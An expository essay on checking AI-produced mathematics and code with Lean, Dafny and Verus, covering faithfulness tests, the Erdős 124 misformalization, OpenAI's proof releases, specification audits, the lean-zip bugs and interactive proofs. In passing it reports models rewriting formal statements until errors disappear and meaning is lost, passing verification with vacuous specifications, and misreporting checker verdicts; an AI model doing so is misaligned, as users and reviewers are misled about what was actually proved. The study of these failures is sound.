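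Their own system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search the library and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2% of the total), of which the judges accepted 131 (57.7% of the total). Three human reviewers then checked all 67 rejections. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations and considered the other 13 faithful. So at least 27% of the statements that compiled were mistranslated.

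Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's error messages, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional statements that compiled. A model that keeps rewriting a statement until the error disappears may also remove part of the statement's meaning.

More recent models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted on a single attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A further review attributed only four of the two models' 54 combined rejections to translation errors. That review was not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers. Textbook statements are also easier to translate, because the library already defines many of the concepts. Still, the 27% figure shouldn't be taken as the error rate of current models.

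### Tests of faithfulness

#### Human reading

Researchers judge the other tests by comparing them with human readers, who don't always agree. When Zhang and colleagues had three people review a random sample of translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. One disagreement was about a function that preserves multiplication. The Lean version did not state this property separately, because it used a type of function that has the property by definition. All three reviewers understood the mathematics, but two rejected the translation and one accepted it because they disagreed about what counts as stating the property.

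Reading is also slow. In the procedure described in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025), language models find a proof and translate it into Lean, and a human only confirms that the premises and the conclusion match the original theorem. The paper reports solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures. But a notice at the front warns readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because formalization, which people partly carry out, was taking much longer than expected.

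#### A learned judge

Learned judges are fast, and requiring two of them to agree is fairly safe. Zhang and colleagues' human expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that both judges had accepted, or 95.7%, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98.5%. The judges were also too strict, since human reviewers considered about a fifth of the rejected translations faithful.

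Adding the second judge made little difference. Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted across all the systems. If both judges tend to miss the same errors, their agreement is little better evidence than one judge's verdict.

#### Translation back into English

A judge that has just read "sort a list" may read the formal statement as being about sorting even when it isn't. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having one model translate the formal statement into plain English without seeing the original sentence. Another model then compares the translation with the original. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the blind translation described a program that removes the last element, which made the mistake obvious.

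The test covered 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. A third of the pairs were rewordings with the same meaning, so a judge could not do well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful statements that the method accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it caught. Across the four languages, a single judge given a list of harmless rewordings scored between 83.0 and 88.9, while the two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1.

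Most of that gain came from accepting more of the faithful statements. For Lean, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so the method with the better average let through almost three times as many errors. This makes it a worse choice for certifying claims. Its advantage in average score also shrank with better judges and almost disappeared with the strongest one.

#### Numerical spot checks

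If a formal statement is an equation, a program can put in numbers and compare the two sides. Mei and Douglas do this at sample points with a separate numerical library. This can reveal a wrong sign or factor without anyone having to judge what the statement means. On the data set from *Beyond Compilation*, their check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found defects in all 41.

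Many of these defects were in the textbooks. One statement gave a bound for functions f that are smooth in the complex sense on and around the unit disk, with f(0) not zero. It claimed that a single constant C satisfies

|1 − (the first m + 1 terms of the power series of f, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

for every m and every z in the disk. Take f(z) = e^z and m = 1. The series begins 1 + z, so the left side is |z|, and the bound requires |z| ≤ C|z|². This means C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches zero. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false statement, so the judges who called it faithful were right. A test of faithfulness alone would not have exposed the problem.

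Spot checks work only for statements that a computer can evaluate, which excludes most definitions, limits and infinite sums. They can also miss an exception at a single point, or a Lean statement that covers fewer cases than the original. If the original covers all numbers and the translation only positive ones, the two will agree on every positive number sampled.

#### Vacuity checks

Mei and Douglas found the contradiction in the Fresnel entry by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and rechecking the same proof in Lean. If the proof still works, it does not depend on the conclusion, so the theorem's hypotheses are probably contradictory. This check needs a finished proof. It detects only statements that have contradictory hypotheses or are so trivial that a standard command proves them, so a substantial theorem about the wrong subject passes.

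Mei and Douglas reject a statement if any of their checks flags it. The table compares this combination of checks with three judges on three data sets. The first figure in each cell is the share of accepted statements that were labelled wrong, and the second is the share of statements labelled correct that the method flagged.

| Method | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet (undergraduate problems) |
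|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer (GPT-5.5 judging each part) | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

The combined checks let through the smallest share of errors on all three sets, but on two of them they also flagged over a third of the statements labelled correct. Some of those flags were justified, because the labels contain mistakes. The share of errors let through also depends on how many statements were wrong to begin with. In the special-functions set, 289 of 471 statements were wrong, some of them deliberately altered, and the combined checks accepted five of those 289. Their error rate would be lower on a set with fewer wrong statements.

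#### Proof that two versions are equivalent

Lean's kernel can confirm that two formal statements are equivalent by checking proofs that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 40 translations that their expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same sentence, making 183 pairs. Lean proved 113 of the pairs equivalent, and the other 70 remained unresolved.

Two statements can also be logically equivalent without meaning the same thing, because any two proven theorems imply each other. Given a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one can prove "if 2 + 2 = 4, then the Riemann Hypothesis" without using 2 + 2 = 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore also required each proof to use the statement it started from.

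Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, try to do without a trusted formal version. They imagine all the translations that competent mathematicians would accept, and call a candidate F ε-faithful if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε,

where I is one of those translations picked at random and T is Lean's library. Since nobody can list all the acceptable translations, their method uses probes instead. A language model writes statements that should follow from the English sentence, and others from which the sentence should follow. The method translates these too, and tests whether Lean can prove the same relationships for the candidate. On the authors' own benchmark of 2,183 pairs, it caught 89.6% of the mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful statements. A learned judge caught 63.3%.

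Taken literally, their definition has the problem described above. If F and all the acceptable translations are theorems of T, they are all equivalent, and F counts as faithful whatever it is about. The method still works in practice because each probe gets at most 30 seconds, which is rarely enough to prove a deep theorem from scratch, so it tests whether two statements have the same easy consequences. A model also translates the probes, so if it misreads a word in the sentence, it may misread that word in the probes too.

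### What a perfect kernel can add

Suppose 100 formal statements have passed the tests of faithfulness, and 95 of them really are faithful, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues found for their two judges. An error-free kernel then accepts a proof of each statement. Of these proofs, 95 establish the corresponding English claims. The other five establish something else, and their English claims may be true or false.

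Let f be the share of faithful statements and t the share of mistranslated claims that happen to be true anyway. The share of true English claims is then f + (1 − f)t. If f is 95% and three of the five mistranslated claims are true, 98 of the 100 claims are true, but the proofs establish only 95 of them. The kernel's error rate was already zero, so it isn't in the formula, and running four more kernels would change nothing. Raising f to 99% would establish four more claims. If translation mistakes are independent, the chance that the proofs establish all the claims in an answer with ten of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

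The proof search can also change f, because some statements are easier to prove than others. Suppose the search succeeds for only 60 of the 95 faithful statements. If it also proves all five mistranslations, because their hypotheses are contradictory, the share of faithful statements among the proven ones falls to 60 out of 65, or 92%. If it proves only one mistranslation, because the other four are false, the share rises to 60 out of 61, or 98%. An error rate measured before the proof search may therefore be wrong for the proven theorems.

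### Erdős problem 124

Problem 124, one of hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left open, became a well-known case in which a correct proof established a weaker statement than the one intended. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev announced that Aristotle had solved the problem in Lean without human help, working from a formal statement in a public collection.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of several given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power used at most once. The bases d must be chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

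Whether a known and fairly simple argument applies depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base supplies a 1, since 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 7⁰ = 1, and the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each of these is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, and the argument shows that a list with that property can produce every whole number. Without the 1s, the list begins with 3, so the argument fails at the first term.

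The formal statement allowed the 1s. The harder version, which Erdős and three co-authors published in 1996, does not, and Aristotle's proof left it open. The translators were only partly to blame, because Erdős later restated the problem without making clear whether 1 counted. The one clear error in the formal file was requiring the fractions to add up to exactly 1 rather than at least 1, which weakened the theorem further. The kernel could not have detected either problem, but Alexeev noticed the second, and Aristotle proved the corrected version too.

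A month later, Lean users discussed how to handle such announcements in a thread that Rute (2025) started, titled *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. Alexeev wrote there that "misformalization is the biggest problem for non-adversarial situations".

### OpenAI's proof releases

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems, all found by an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the same model to write up the arguments, and it then formalized each one in Lean. The company credited the mathematics to the model but took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

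Quartz (2026) took the absence of "sorry" from the proofs as a sign that every step had been verified. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the formal theorems match the ones in the manuscript. To help readers check the match, OpenAI included a file that lists twelve main results, each with the name of its formal statement, its location and the axioms it uses. As the consultancy noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), readers can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not begun.

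Twelve statements may still involve a lot of reading. One of the results, "There is a group that is not sofic", takes one line to state, but its meaning depends on the formal definition of "sofic". Roughly, a group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is. If the formal definition were slightly too demanding, non-sofic groups would be easy to find and the theorem would be worthless. The reader therefore has to check the definition and any other definitions it uses.

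In October OpenAI released far more material with less checking. It published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from a model it had tested on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a formal version (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. OpenAI warned that unformalized results could contain mistakes (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The company consulted a group of mathematicians on how to publish the collection, but they have not endorsed the findings (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

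The results in the collection therefore have different levels of support. Where a result has no formal version, someone has to read the whole argument without a kernel to catch mistakes such as a sign error that invalidates a step. OpenAI plans to add more formal versions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, and reviewers will have to compare each new formal statement with the English.

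### From the verdict back to English

Chatbot users want an answer in English, so a model usually has to translate the checker's result back, and it can make mistakes here too. It might report "not proved" as "false", or shorten "owed a refund if the purchase date is right" to "owed a refund". It might also take the theorem r − c ≥ 0 about natural numbers and tell the shop's owner that she cannot make a loss. As Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, the certificate covers the solver's verdict on a formula, not the sentence the user reads.

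Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, measured how often such explanations go wrong without anyone trying to interfere. For each of 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures, one model explained the certificate in English, another tried to reconstruct it from the explanation alone, and an ordinary program compared the reconstruction with the original. The best of 16 pairs of general-purpose language models scored 76.1%, and a small network trained for the task scored 90.0%. Some of the failures were mistakes in the reconstruction rather than the explanation, so the share of accurate explanations is probably somewhat higher than these scores.

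The score penalises facts the explanation adds but not facts it omits. Rodriguez and colleagues measure omissions separately and treat them largely as an editorial choice. This makes sense for a summary of a long certificate, but it is riskier when the omitted fact is a hypothesis, because a theorem can be false without its hypothesis.

These losses add to those from the first translation. If 95% of the formal statements are faithful and 98% of the reports on them are accurate, both hold for about 93% of the answers, assuming the errors are independent. The simplest way to avoid the second loss is to have a program output a fixed sentence, such as "The checker proved the following statement", followed by the formal statement. This cannot misreport the verdict, but someone has to write a sentence for every kind of result, and many users can't read the formal statement.

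### Why faithfulness has no complete formal test

Pollack's point that one side of the comparison is in ordinary language applies to all these tests. Comparing the sentence formally with a Lean theorem requires translating it first, and the same question then arises about whether that translation is faithful. A proof that two translations are equivalent does not rule out that both are wrong in the same way. This is also why Mohammad and Sheikh's definition has to refer to what competent mathematicians would accept, which is a fact about people that no kernel can derive from the axioms.

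One could define a restricted English in which every sentence has exactly one formal meaning. A program could then translate those sentences reliably. But users would have to know the meanings, and a chatbot's ordinary sentences would still need translating into the restricted language.

Mathematicians can reasonably reply that they have no formal test of whether a definition of "prime number" captures what people mean by the word either, and nobody worries about it. If a statement is short and uses definitions that thousands of other theorems share, competent readers can agree on what it means. A mistake in a shared definition would probably come to light, because familiar theorems would fail or absurd ones would become provable. Sutherland used this idea when he derived known equivalents of the Riemann hypothesis from the formal version. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization applies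 it in advance. Reviewers examine each new problem, and the problems mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of additional setup.

The reply is convincing for famous conjectures. Almost a year before Alpöge's proof, Elliot Glazer already considered the formal Riemann hypothesis thoroughly scrutinised, as he wrote in Rute's thread. Timothy Chow thought an ordinary lemma in a new paper was much harder to check. Even with an honest and cooperative author, he wrote, the average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the one in the text. Many areas also lack shared definitions. Joseph Myers counted over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files, not yet in Mathlib, in a collection of formal conjectures.

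Reviewers are hard to find for a chatbot's everyday answers. Anyone who knows Lean would notice within seconds that r − c ≥ 0 subtracts natural numbers, but the shop's owner would have to find such a person to check a sentence she wanted to rely on that afternoon.

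## Claims about what a program does

Code is already written in a language with exact rules, so a claim about a program needs less translation than most of a chatbot's sentences. In "This function sorts a list", only the word "sorts" still needs a formal definition. A specification is a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do.

### What sorting means

The obvious specification for a sorting function is that its output is in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. Amster and colleagues use this example to explain why a verified program can still be the wrong program. Their test set includes 182 cases in which the specification doesn't match the English request. The specifications are written for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and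 Dafny accepts the program in all 182 cases.

The specification also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input, and this is easy to get slightly wrong. If both lists only have to contain the same values, a function may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Requiring equal lengths as well doesn't help, because 1, 1, 3 has the right values and the right length. Every value has to occur equally often in both lists. For an input x and an output y, the two conditions are

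y[i] ≤ y[j] whenever i < j, and count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v.

For a list of numbers, only one y meets both conditions, so no wrong answer can meet them. The conditions don't cover speed, though. A function that tries one rearrangement after another until it finds one in order meets them, even though a list of 20 different numbers has more than two quintillion rearrangements.

Both are postconditions, which must hold when the function finishes. Many functions also have a precondition, which restricts the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, gives the example of a function that removes the item at position k, with the precondition that k is smaller than the length of the list. If another part of the program calls the function with k = 5 on a list whose positions run from 0 to 4, the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

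### From code to proof obligations

A verifier splits the claim that a program meets its specification into smaller statements called proof obligations. Take insertion sort, which goes through the list from left to right and moves each item to its proper place among the items before it. The verifier can't run this loop on every possible list, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here the invariant is that after i passes the first i items are in ascending order, and the whole list is a rearrangement of the input. For a list of length n, the main obligations are:

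1. The invariant holds at the start. When i is 0, there are no items to be out of order, and the list hasn't changed.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If the first i items are in order and the next one goes in after every item that is no larger, the first i + 1 items are in order. Moving an item doesn't change how often any value occurs.
3. The invariant gives the postcondition at the end. By then i equals n, so the whole list is in order.
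4. The loop ends, because n − i is a whole number that falls by one in each pass and cannot go below zero.
5. No step reads or writes outside the list.

Together these cover lists of every length. If a bug stopped the loop one pass early, i would be n − 1 at the end, and the third obligation would fail because the last item might still be out of place.

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, pass the obligations to an automatic solver, so their users must trust the solver too. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proofs and the kernel checks them. Solvers also need help, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) lists what a model may have to add before Verus accepts a program, including loop invariants, intermediate assertions and a quantity that shrinks until the loop stops. When a solver fails, it often gives little indication of why, whereas Lean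 shows which steps remain, which helps a model correct its proof.

### Proofs and tests

Most programmers test a sorting function by running it on a selection of lists. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate how easily this can miss a rare bug. If a program fails on a share ε of inputs and a tester picks k inputs at random, the chance that the program passes every test is (1 − ε)^k. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 such tests.

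Good testers deliberately choose inputs where they know programmers make mistakes, such as the empty list and lists with repeated values. But they can't anticipate every mistake. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search had a bug in the step that finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. In very long arrays, which nobody had tested, the sum exceeded the largest value the variable could hold and wrapped around to a negative number.

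A proof would have exposed this bug only if its premises described the computer's arithmetic. If they described ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, the calculation would be correct and the proof would succeed. Dafny's standard integers are unlimited, whereas in Verus the model also has to prove that no calculation overflows. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) suggests this difference as one reason models do worse in Verus than in Dafny.

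Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, but a verifier only has to check a proof about a single program. Many programs that pass their tests never get such a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for VERINA's 189 tasks, and 142 passed the tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct and, if those failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, which left 113 without a verdict. Many of the 113 are probably correct, since the tasks are fairly simple, but the experiment can't confirm this.

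### How often models produce verified code

Benchmarks differ in how much the model has to supply. Bursuc and colleagues provide a formal specification and ask for the code and the proof, a task they call vericoding. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model to write the specification and prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses whole repositories, in which many functions depend on one another. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports results for newer models on CLEVER and an audit of the benchmark.

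| Benchmark | The model has to write | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding | Code and proof | Best single model: 67.5% in Dafny (Claude Opus 4.1), 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean (both GPT-5) | Bursuc and colleagues |
| VERINA | Proof, in one attempt | 4.9% (o3) | Ye and colleagues |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proofs | 1 of 161 (best of several early-2025 models) | Thakur and colleagues |
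| CLEVER | Specification, code and proofs | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Sosso and colleagues |
| VeriContest | Proof, in one attempt | 13.95% (GPT-5.5) | *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* |
| Vero | Code and proofs for a repository | 27 of 43 (GPT-5.5) | Ye and colleagues |

The better-known vericoding success rates, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it.

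Writing code is no longer the main difficulty. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92.18% of tasks. Its low proof score comes from a single attempt without feedback, and agents that can run Lean and try again do much better. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 100 proof tasks from software repositories, or 89 if solutions with disallowed axioms are excluded. The single-digit success rates of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models.

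Large programs are still hard to verify. In Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories, because the specifications it missed tended to need a shared set of lemmas that it never found. In a few cases, agents replaced a fast algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. These programs were still correct because the specifications didn't include any requirements for speed.

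### How often the specification is adequate

Specifications are often wrong even when experts write them. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Fifteen specifications required both a valid input and a correct output, when they should have required a correct output only for valid inputs. No program can meet those 15, because someone can always supply an invalid input. Other errors made the specification too weak, and Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications.

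The audit also changes how to read CLEVER's scores. Claude succeeded on 59 entries when its specification had to match the official one, but on 151 of the 157 feasible entries when Sosso and colleagues accepted any specification that the agents considered a valid reading of the task. The higher figure depends on the agents' judgment, although people inspected their reasoning. One of the four infeasible entries would have required proving the Collatz conjecture, which is still open.

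Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how misleading a high verification rate can be. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified code through Dafny. On a standard set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those, Dafny checked such things as whether the program terminates but no general condition on its result, so a sorting function could have passed without any requirement that its output be in order.

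Their own system does require a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and the software tools were correct, the specifications must have allowed wrong results. Tests are still useful after a proof because they can reveal a mistake in the specification.

Specifications for real software are harder to write because bug reports are vague. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects. In one issue, a histogram's plot cut off part of the data. The specification requires the plot's boundary to enclose every data point and each of its sides to touch at least one. Without the second condition, an enormous plot with the data in one corner would pass.

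When Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix the issues, about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples. Giving it a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specification before attempting a fix brought no improvement, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour, like the sorting specification that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

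The proofs in *SWE-Proof* also apply to a translation of the software rather than the software itself. The verifiers can't check ordinary Python, so a model rewrites the relevant code in a language they can. Functions that the new code calls but doesn't change become axioms. Automated tests compare the rewritten code with the original on at least 100,000 inputs, and other tests check for violations of the axioms. The guarantee for the real program therefore depends partly on testing.

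### The lean-zip case

In April 2026 a compression library called lean-zip provided a practical test of what verification covers. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean, as a version of the widely used library zlib, and had proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The guarantee that decompressing a compressed file returns the original is useful, but it doesn't require the compressed version to be any smaller. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, while an attacker can send a file that no compressor would create.

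*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then let the agent attack it. The agent found two bugs in about 105 million runs.

The first was a denial-of-service flaw, which let an outsider crash the program. A ZIP file has a header that gives the size of the compressed contents. Lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking the figure against the actual size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed it. The agents had proved theorems about compression and decompression but none about the archive reader.

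The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as in Java's binary search. The program could then write far more data than the memory could hold, and such overflows can let an attacker take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug. The bug was not in the kernel, so it gave no reason to doubt that the theorems followed from their premises.

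None of the properties proved about lean-zip failed. The round-trip theorem is about functions as Lean defines them, and applying it to a running program requires assuming that the computer runs those functions correctly. Fixing the runtime and checking the file size would leave the theorem and its proof unchanged. The fuzzing also found no memory errors in the application code, which is impressive because compression libraries written in C have had such errors for decades.

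This defence is right about the theorem, but the blog post also describes lean-zip as "guaranteed by Lean to be entirely free of implementation bugs". The crash refutes that much broader claim. If opening a 156-byte file takes down a server, the harm to its user is the same even though the fault was in a part without theorems. A chatbot that calls such a library "verified" should state which functions the proofs cover and what they establish.

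Earlier research on verified software had found a similar pattern. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers, which turn source code into machine code, on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation stages. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers coordinate over a network, and found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions, mostly about the points where verified code meets unverified code. Testers with limited time should therefore start with those points and the parts that no theorem covers.

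## Checking an answer without redoing the work

Proving that a function sorts every possible list can be a lot of work. If the owner of the web shop only needs one list sorted, she can check that one result against the specification instead. The function may have bugs that affect other lists, but they don't matter for this one.

Sorting is easy, so she saves little. For harder problems, a checker can confirm answers that it could never have found.

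### Certificates in one message

In the simplest arrangement, a prover (the person or program that supplies the answer) sends one certificate and the checker reads it. For example, the factor 83 certifies that 8,051 isn't prime. This also works for a 600-digit number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit factors almost instantly, though nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them from their product.

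Many scheduling and design problems come down to whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions, called clauses. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Making x and y both true meets the first three, as anyone can confirm by reading them. No assignment meets all four. A checker could try every combination of two variables, but 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The prover therefore sends a log of deductions, each of which adds a clause that follows from earlier ones. Here the log has two steps:

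- Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. If x were false, clause 1 would require y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which no assignment can meet, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

Each step in the log lists the clauses it uses in the right order, so the checker never has to search. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking a log in this format can now take less time than the original solving.

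A log can also contain steps that the checker must accept without checking. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes an exhaustive search in which a program keeps adding clauses to rule out cases it has already dealt with. The solver did not deduce these clauses, so the log marks them as trusted additions. The certificate uses them as premises, so its reliability depends on the program that added them.

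Logs can also be enormous. There may be no short certificate that a formula can't be satisfied, as Cook's account of NP and coNP implies, but a checker that can ask questions doesn't need one.

### Asking random questions

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a one-message certificate to a proof in a book, which the reader can check but not question. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random, and accepts a small risk of error.

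The sum-check protocol, which dates from 1990, is a good example. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 3 adds up to 17 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The checker could add 3 + 3 + 5 + 6, but suppose it can calculate g only once.

1. The prover sends 5X + 6. This should be g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum over y with x left open. The checker tries X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed.
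2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and puts it in for X. The result is 56, so the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 56.
3. The prover sends 10Y + 23, which should be g(10, Y). The checker tries Y = 0 and Y = 1 and gets 23 + 33 = 56.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 20. Putting it in for Y gives 223, or 29 modulo 97.
5. The checker calculates g(10, 20) itself. This is 200 + 20 + 3 = 223, again 29 modulo 97, so it accepts the claim.

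Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 18. It can't send 5X + 6, because 6 + 11 is not 18. It could send 6X + 6, which passes the first check because 6 + 12 = 18. But two different lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 97, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the prover has another false claim to defend. If the checker picks 10, for example, the prover has to show that the next sum is 66, when it is really 56. In the second round, one more number out of 97 would let the prover escape. If the checker picks neither number, it catches the false claim in the last step. A false sum therefore passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. Three independent runs reduce this to less than one in 100,000.

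*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a general bound of n × d/|F|, where n is the number of variables, d the degree of the polynomial and |F| the size of the number system. The term xy gives g a total degree of 2, so the bound here is 4/97. Counting the degree in each variable separately gives a tighter bound of 2/97, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) uses that variant. Either way, the checker has to reject messages whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could send a complicated polynomial that equals 5X + 6 everywhere except at X = 1, where its value is one too large. That polynomial would pass the first check, and the checker would miss the false claim on 96 of the 97 possible challenges.

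The prover also mustn't know the challenges in advance. If it knew the first challenge would be 10, it could support the false sum of 18 by sending 56X + 78. Modulo 97, this gives the required 18 in the first check and the true value of 56 at X = 10, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. A recording of the exchange is therefore weak evidence for anyone else, who can't tell whether the checker chose the challenges at random. By contrast, anyone can check the factor 83 by doing the multiplication.

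The saving appears with more variables. With 50, the prover still has to add over a quadrillion terms, but the checker needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of g. The checker also needs a prime much larger than 97. With 97, the bound would be at least 50/97, and the checker couldn't tell a sum of 17 from one of 114, because both leave the same remainder when divided by 97.

This also solves the problem of long logs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Multiplying the expressions for all the clauses gives a polynomial that is 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones. A prover can convince the checker that a formula can't be satisfied by showing that this sum is 0, without sending a refutation.

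### What IP = PSPACE adds

IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an interactive proof can establish every "yes". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. The two classes are equal, as *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes in its summary of the theory.

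PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as claims that an NP problem has no solution. It also includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win within a limited number of moves. A satisfying assignment is a single list, but a winning strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, so writing it out can take exponentially many lines. An interactive proof can convince the checker that the strategy exists without anyone writing it out.

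The randomness is essential because a prover that could predict every question could send all its answers in one message, and the verifier could then check only problems in NP. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, though most complexity theorists believe it is.

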